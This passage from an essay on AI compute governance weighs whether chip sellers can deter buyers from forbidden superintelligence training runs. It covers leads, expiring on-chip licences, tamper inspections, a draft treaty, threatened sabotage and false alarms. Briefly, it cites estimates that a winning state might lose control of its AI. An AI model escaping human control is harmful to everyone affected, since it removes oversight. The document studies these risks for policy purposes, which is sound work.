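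Current AI methods make a sudden jump less likely than early writers on superintelligence assumed. Pimpale explains in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that many of them expected explicitly programmed systems that could improve themselves within hours or weeks. Today's models need long training runs, so even very fast progress would take months or years. Several projects could speed up at about the same time, and perhaps none would get far ahead.

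Armed forces also have to adopt what researchers invent. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) criticises the assumption that a state which develops a powerful AI will also integrate it effectively into its military. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about testing, doctrine and bureaucracy, which change far more slowly than software.

A few slow steps can use up most of a lead. Suppose a weapon would take ten years to develop and deploy today, and 30 per cent of that time goes on tests and construction that AI can't speed up. If the rest went ten times as fast, the project would still take 3.7 years. For the project to finish within seven months, the slow steps would have to make up less than 6 per cent of the original time, even if everything else took no time.

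### Measured leads and what they imply

The leads measured so far are short. In the longer essay, Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and warns that it could easily reverse. Epoch AI found a similar gap between downloadable and closed models in cyberattack skills. Pimpale suspects that companies stay close to each other largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and expects this to change if governments start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which could make leads longer.

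A seven-month lead is less than a third of the shortest time Pimpale expects a disarming strike to take, so it would be enough only if automated research lengthened it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this acceleration in research are arguably visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents now play. But Cunningham and colleagues found that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself, which suggests that automation would not yet lengthen a seven-month lead by much.

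These findings affect p, the chance that a bid succeeds. The run has to produce a clear lead, the lead has to last, and the government has to turn it into power before its rivals adapt. Leaders who gave each of these steps a 60 per cent chance would put p at 22 per cent, just below the 23 per cent at which a buyer violates when W = 2 and λ = 0. With even odds on each step, p is 12.5 per cent. (This treats the steps as independent. A very large breakthrough would make all three more likely, which would raise p.)

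With W = 10, the same buyer would violate if it put its overall chance of success at just over 3 per cent, so it would comply only if it gave each step less than about a one-in-three chance. Short leads and slow institutions are therefore good reasons to expect a bid to fail, but they would not deter a buyer that saw the prize as enormous.

Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike matter more for W, because they put the largest prizes out of reach. Suppose a buyer sees a 20 per cent chance of subnuclear dominance, which is worth 2 and leaves it fully dependent on its suppliers. With K = 0.3 and certain detection, violating is worth 0.90, less than the 1 it gets from complying. Now suppose it thinks one in ten of those successes would become a strategic monopoly worth 10. Violating is then worth 1.07, so it goes ahead. Because a 2 per cent chance of a very large prize is enough to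 change the decision, the seller would need to convince the buyer that a disarming strike is almost impossible.

### What leaders and experts say

American leaders often describe AI as a race with a winner. President Trump said in September 2026 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report, and claimed that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In 2024 the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive work.

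Such statements do not show that anyone expects a single run to be decisive, since a government can want to win a competition that it expects to last for decades. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would make little sense if the contest were about to end. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that the dominant view in American politics still favored keeping a general technological lead, which need not involve a race to superintelligence.

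Some people in the AI industry have gone further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Also in 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He described the possible result as an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments that compete with the United States may read these essays as statements of intent.

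The evidence about Chinese leaders, who matter more to a chip seller, is thinner and more mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence in 2025, with over $53 billion of investment. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will scale up to superintelligence. A buyer who shared that scepticism would think a forbidden training run unlikely to succeed, so the threat of a cut-off would probably deter that buyer.

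Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. This is one analyst's estimate, based on arguments about Chinese intelligence gathering and the likely pace of AI progress. The estimate allows for the chance that Chinese leaders will find such scenarios too speculative to take seriously.

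The 70 per cent is the chance that China's leaders will hold this expectation, not the chance they would give to losing. The expectation concerns what an American victory would mean for China. Chinese leaders could fear that victory and still doubt that one forbidden run of their own would bring them a decisive lead. The estimate therefore bears mainly on V, the value of complying for a buyer that may be overtaken.

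How far V falls depends on further doubts a rival government might have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three: whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that put each at even odds would see a 12.5 per cent danger. If disaster would leave it with nothing, V is 0.875, and its critical success chance at W = 2 falls only from 23 to 21 per cent. If it saw a 50 per cent danger, the critical chance would be 17 per cent, as calculated earlier.

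Specialists also disagree. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that being the only one with powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive advantage, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

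Rendall and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. That could make a lead very valuable or benefit several countries at once, and the survey results don't show which.

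The same researchers worry that the winner might lose control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of such disasters at 10 per cent or more. If a buyer put the risk at 15 per cent, as Roussel and colleagues do, and valued that outcome at zero, the average value of success would fall from 2 to 1.7, and the critical chance would rise from 23 to 30 per cent. If success were worth 10 before this adjustment, the critical chance would rise only from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect leaders who feel they are falling behind to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

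Belief in a decisive advantage could also spread quickly. Lonergan warns that if people generally agree that superintelligence would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no effective way to deter states from developing it. But Lonergan sees some promise in threatening what AI development depends on, including energy and advanced chips.

### Companies, states and leaders

The threat of a chip cutoff affects different buyers differently. A company depends on its customers, and without new chips it would lose them to competitors. It also has little chance of turning a model into military power by itself. In an essay on decisive advantage, Pimpale notes that capabilities that work by openly threatening others usually belong to states, while a company could hold a weapon only if it kept it secret. Even with a commercial lead, a company would still have to buy chips and obey the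 law.

A state that fears a rival may make a risky bid purely in self-defence. It can also spread the cost of a cut-off across its whole economy, and it may have its own chip factories.

A leadership that fears losing power may care less about the country's access to chips than about staying in office, because ordinary citizens and businesses would suffer much of the harm from a cut-off. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain unprecedented power at home. A leadership that wanted AI for this purpose would not have to disarm any foreign rival, so nuclear deterrence would not prevent it. Even a temporary lead in AI might be enough to secure its rule.

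The next table puts these differences into the model of one forbidden run. The values are illustrative, chosen to show how the three kinds of buyer differ, and detection is assumed to be certain.

| Buyer | V | W | K | λ | Violates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 45% |
| State that fears a rival | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Leadership that fears losing power | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12% |

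The company stands to gain the most but is the easiest to deter, because it would lose almost everything in a cut-off. The leadership is the hardest to deter because it expects so little from complying, even though success would only let it keep what it has. The result depends heavily on how much the leaders themselves would suffer from a cut-off. If a chip shortage would certainly bring them down, K would be 0.2, and they would need a 22 per cent chance of success.

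A seller may find it hard to tell which kind of buyer it is dealing with, because a sale to a company may also be a sale to a government. Patell and Guest note that a government can buy capabilities from private companies or become more closely involved with them over time. They also cite a study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

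The buyer's aims can also change after the sale. Patell and Guest point out that governments get new leaders, leaders reconsider their goals, and dominance may look more attractive as it comes within reach. Chips last for years, so a cautious government could leave a large stock of them to a successor willing to gamble.

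## Proposals that act before a violator's lead is secured

A seller that could disable chips after delivering them would have less to fear from such a successor. Refusing new sales lowers the chance of success in a two-month bid only from 40 to 37 per cent, because the violator keeps every chip it already has. A stronger response has to come during the forbidden run or soon afterwards, and either take away computing power the violator is using or help its rivals catch up before its lead is secure.

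Every such response is delayed because someone has to discover the violation, governments have to agree on what they have found, and the measure they choose takes time to work. If inspectors find the training run a month after it ends and governments argue for another two weeks, a violator that needs two months to secure its lead has already had six weeks, and by then even a penalty that takes effect overnight does little good.

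### Licences that expire

CNAS proposes an operating licence for each data-centre chip. A protected component, the security module, would let the chip run only with a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The issuer could refuse renewal if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. Some commercial hardware already uses such licences. CNAS suggests introducing them through firmware updates on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely.

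*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a sturdier version, with thousands of small, independent checking circuits on each chip. Each circuit's allowance is zero when the chip powers up, rises when the circuit receives a licence, and falls with every operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing some essential part of the chip's work. Each licence must match a fresh random number from the circuit, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100, and licences would last a day or a few days.

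The chip stops working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. A seller needs this because it cannot reliably send a stop command to a chip that is in an unknown place with no internet connection. Smuggled chips would also stop working once their licences ran out.

An expiring licence can't stop a chip whose safeguards the owner has defeated, but it still stops the rest, and a training run may need only a small part of the owner's stock. In Shavit's example, a year-long run takes 4,000 of 100,000 chips. If the owner had unlocked only those 4,000, the other 96,000 would stop within days of the last renewal. The earlier estimates for a large cluster imply 0.02 to 2 copies of a model per chip, so the violator could run 80 to 8,000 copies instead of 2,000 to 200,000.

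A buyer planning a two-month bid would therefore have to unlock far more chips than the run needs. If, as before, its chance of success is proportional to its usable computing power, and the licences lapse as soon as the run ends, the buyer would have to unlock about 63 per cent of its chips for the bid to be worth making when W = 2, and 9 per cent when W = 10.

Unlocking more chips also makes discovery more likely. If 4 per cent of an owner's chips show signs of tampering, inspectors have to examine 57 at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a tampered one. If 63 per cent do, they need to examine only three. This assumes that tampering always leaves a trace and that inspectors can reach every chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that physical tampering is slow, whereas a single flaw in the software or firmware might unlock many chips quickly, perhaps before any inspector arrived. Putting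 several different circuit designs on each chip would reduce that danger, because one flaw would be unlikely to affect them all.

Expired licences also increase the penalty, because they shut down chips that serve the buyer's companies and public services. If this doubled K from 0.3 to 0.6, the critical success chance at W = 2 and λ = 0 would rise from 23 to 37.5 per cent. At W = 10 it would rise only from about 3 to 6 per cent.

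### Chips that report and chips that refuse

An agreement could use chips that only report what they do, or chips that enforce its rules, for instance by refusing any training run above a certain size that hasn't passed a safety check. Aarne and Petrie expect the reporting kind to be more stable, because rivals can respond to a violation at once instead of staying bound by rules that the violator has escaped.

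Changing enforced rules takes the cryptographic signatures of all or most members, so no member can withdraw suddenly, and weaker members get a lasting say in how others use AI. But a violator that has secretly escaped the rules may be able to keep the other members bound by refusing to sign any change. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

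Enforcement has the advantage when even a short violation could be decisive, because the freedom to respond doesn't help if the response comes too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that so short a violation could be decisive, but only on the assumption that verification worked almost in real time and left the violator only hours.

Even if rivals discover a violation promptly, they need time to train a model of their own. Aarne and Petrie note that an agreement based on reporting leaves everyone with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race. Those chips also make the threat to restart training credible, so an agreement cannot easily remove the danger without weakening the threat.

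Enforcing rules through chips has less of a drawback for a chip seller than it does between equals. If only exported chips enforce the rules, the seller's own programme stays unrestricted and can respond as soon as a buyer evades the rules. Buyers would probably object that such an agreement binds only them. The rules are also hard to write, because a chip working without outside help would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result.

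### Inspections, cluster limits and a draft treaty

Inspections help only if they come early. If inspectors spread the 57 checks evenly over a year, they would take about five months on average to find a tampered chip. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding one within a week, they would have to do all 57 checks that week.

A limit on the size of any one cluster acts sooner, because it slows training. The cluster of 300,000 H100s in the earlier example could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about nine weeks, while one with 30,000 would need about 90. A violator could link several clusters to go faster, but doing so might attract attention. Cluster limits do little to slow deployment, since copies of a finished model can run on small groups of chips.

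In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine inspections and cluster limits in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is one five-hundredth the size of the largest run Epoch AI lists.

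Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be at a declared site. Inspectors would continuously check how its chips were used, with the help of tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a large training run.

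Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors because they do not trust the safeguards on current chips. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. They thought the best available estimate was that these mechanisms needed two to five more years of development.

The plan is weakest against undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. The 4,000 chips in Shavit's example fall between the two. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. At the historical rate of improvement they cite, training a model to a given level takes a third as much computation each year as the year before, so a run that needs 4,000 chips today would need about 440 in two years. Scher and colleagues therefore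 want to ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

A party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection. The country concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, but approval requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and letting both countries gather intelligence independently.

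Enforcement starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. It needs credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty or is about to. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties, including the violator, promise not to retaliate, but the violator's promise gives little assurance because it has already broken the treaty.

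Trade restrictions have the same weakness as supply denial, since a violator may expect to win before the restrictions hurt it. Seizing or destroying chips is different because it also removes those whose safeguards the owner has defeated. The rules on declared sites make both easier because they ensure that every party knows where the chips are.

A country may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties could also install off-switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

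Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan in which the world would dismantle its AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires. They chose instead to keep the chips, because people get a lot of value from existing AI, and to allow limits on yearly production. They accept that there is no political will yet even for this milder plan.

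### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a deterrent that needs no treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power warns its rivals that it will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance. The sabotage could begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help.

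The threat of sabotage deters mainly by denial, because sabotage makes the project less likely to succeed. Sabotage can affect unlocked chips, and even a violator who expects to win cannot dismiss the threat, because sabotage would come before the victory.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must exceed the gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits.

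MIRI considers the red line, automated research, the weakest part of the proposal. Automated research is so close to superintelligence that a state waiting for it would have very little time to react. Companies also approach it gradually, as each model takes over a little more of the work, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than they do. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI replies that this is circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can already see what its rival is doing.

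MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never halted them, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. A state that expects to gain world dominance may accept a delay. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten wider attacks, which would turn a threat of denial into a much more dangerous threat of punishment.

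Hendrycks, one of the three researchers who proposed MAIM, and Khoja answer this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They write that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. A rival can also learn from early, limited sabotage that it has gone too far. Even if the rival pressed on, they argue, the threat would be useful because hardening data centres against attack takes resources away from research.

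The reply is persuasive about vagueness, but less so about monitoring. A vague threat can deter a state that knows roughly what it must avoid, but the state making the threat still has to detect a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to develop once states have a strong reason to want them, which would be too late for a violation that comes first. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. The line would also work at tampering with a governed chip, since that is a distinct act that can leave physical evidence.

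The disagreement over delay matters less to a chip seller because a slower project gives a supply cut-off time to work, although MIRI is right that slowing a project does not prevent superintelligence. In the earlier calculation, a two-month bid had a 37 per cent chance of success and a one-year bid had a 24 per cent chance, so a buyer with W = 2 would break even on the one-year bid. Sabotage that stretched a two-month bid to a year could therefore help to deter a buyer with a modest prize. An attack that only disabled chips during a two-month bid would have to disable more than a third of them to make that buyer comply. Disabling 11 per cent would still leave a 33 per cent chance of success.

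The table compares the proposals by speed, requirements, and effect on a violator that has defeated its chips' safeguards and intends to win.

| Proposal | When it acts | What it needs | Effect on a determined violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Days after the last renewal | Chips with the feature and an issuer willing to refuse | Stops only the chips it has left untouched |
| Frequent inspections | Days to months, depending on their number | Access to every site | None without a further response |
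| Cluster limits | From the start of the run | Tracking of chips and large sites | Slows training unless it can link or hide enough chips |
| Rivals restarting | Weeks or months after discovery | Free chips and working research teams | Shortens its lead but leaves it the model |
| Trade sanctions | Months or years | Cooperation among large economies | Little if it expects to win soon |
| Sabotage, seizure or strikes | Soon after a decision to attack | The location of the chips and a willingness to risk war | Can stop even unlocked chips |

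### Escalation, false alarms and distrust

The responses that would hurt a determined violator most are also the hardest to reverse. After a false alarm, a seller could renew licences it had let lapse for a week, but a government could not undo the bombing of a data centre. Responding to a false alarm is a likely mistake because breakouts should be rare. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a certain country is attempting one, and that monitoring catches 90 per cent of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be genuine.

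Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack with or without a doctrine of sabotage. Gradual steps and regular talks should reduce the danger. They also warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. A doctrine of sabotage could still add to the danger if it led governments to regard attacks on AI programmes as normal.

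With expiring licences, a broken connection could stop chips whose owner had done nothing wrong, and losing every copy of the signing keys would disable them permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, emergency channels, and encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places. Longer licences protect honest owners from accidents, but they also give a violator more time before the chips it hasn't tampered with stop working.

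Buyers may worry more about deliberate misuse. A seller with an off-switch could use it in a trade dispute or a war, and a hidden weakness in the design might let the seller disable chips without admitting it. Aarne and Petrie note the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the security components together, or that each chip could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if the processors disagreed.

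Another safeguard is to let any one of several major states sign a licence, so that a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. This protects a buyer from a single hostile seller, but it undermines the penalty, because a violator in the group could license its own chips. Requiring every state to sign would prevent that, but it would also let any one state shut down the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie see some merit in that power, because it would give lagging states a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

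Distrust can cancel the benefit of the off-switch. In the example above, the switch doubled K and raised the critical success chance from 23 to 37.5 per cent, assuming that a buyer who complied would keep its chips. If the buyer sees a 20 per cent chance of losing them despite complying, the critical chance falls to 30 per cent. If the buyer puts the chance of losing them above about 38 per cent, the switch deters less than a trusted seller's threat to stop sales. A buyer that suspicious would also have a strong reason to build its own chips, and the seller would then have no leverage over it.
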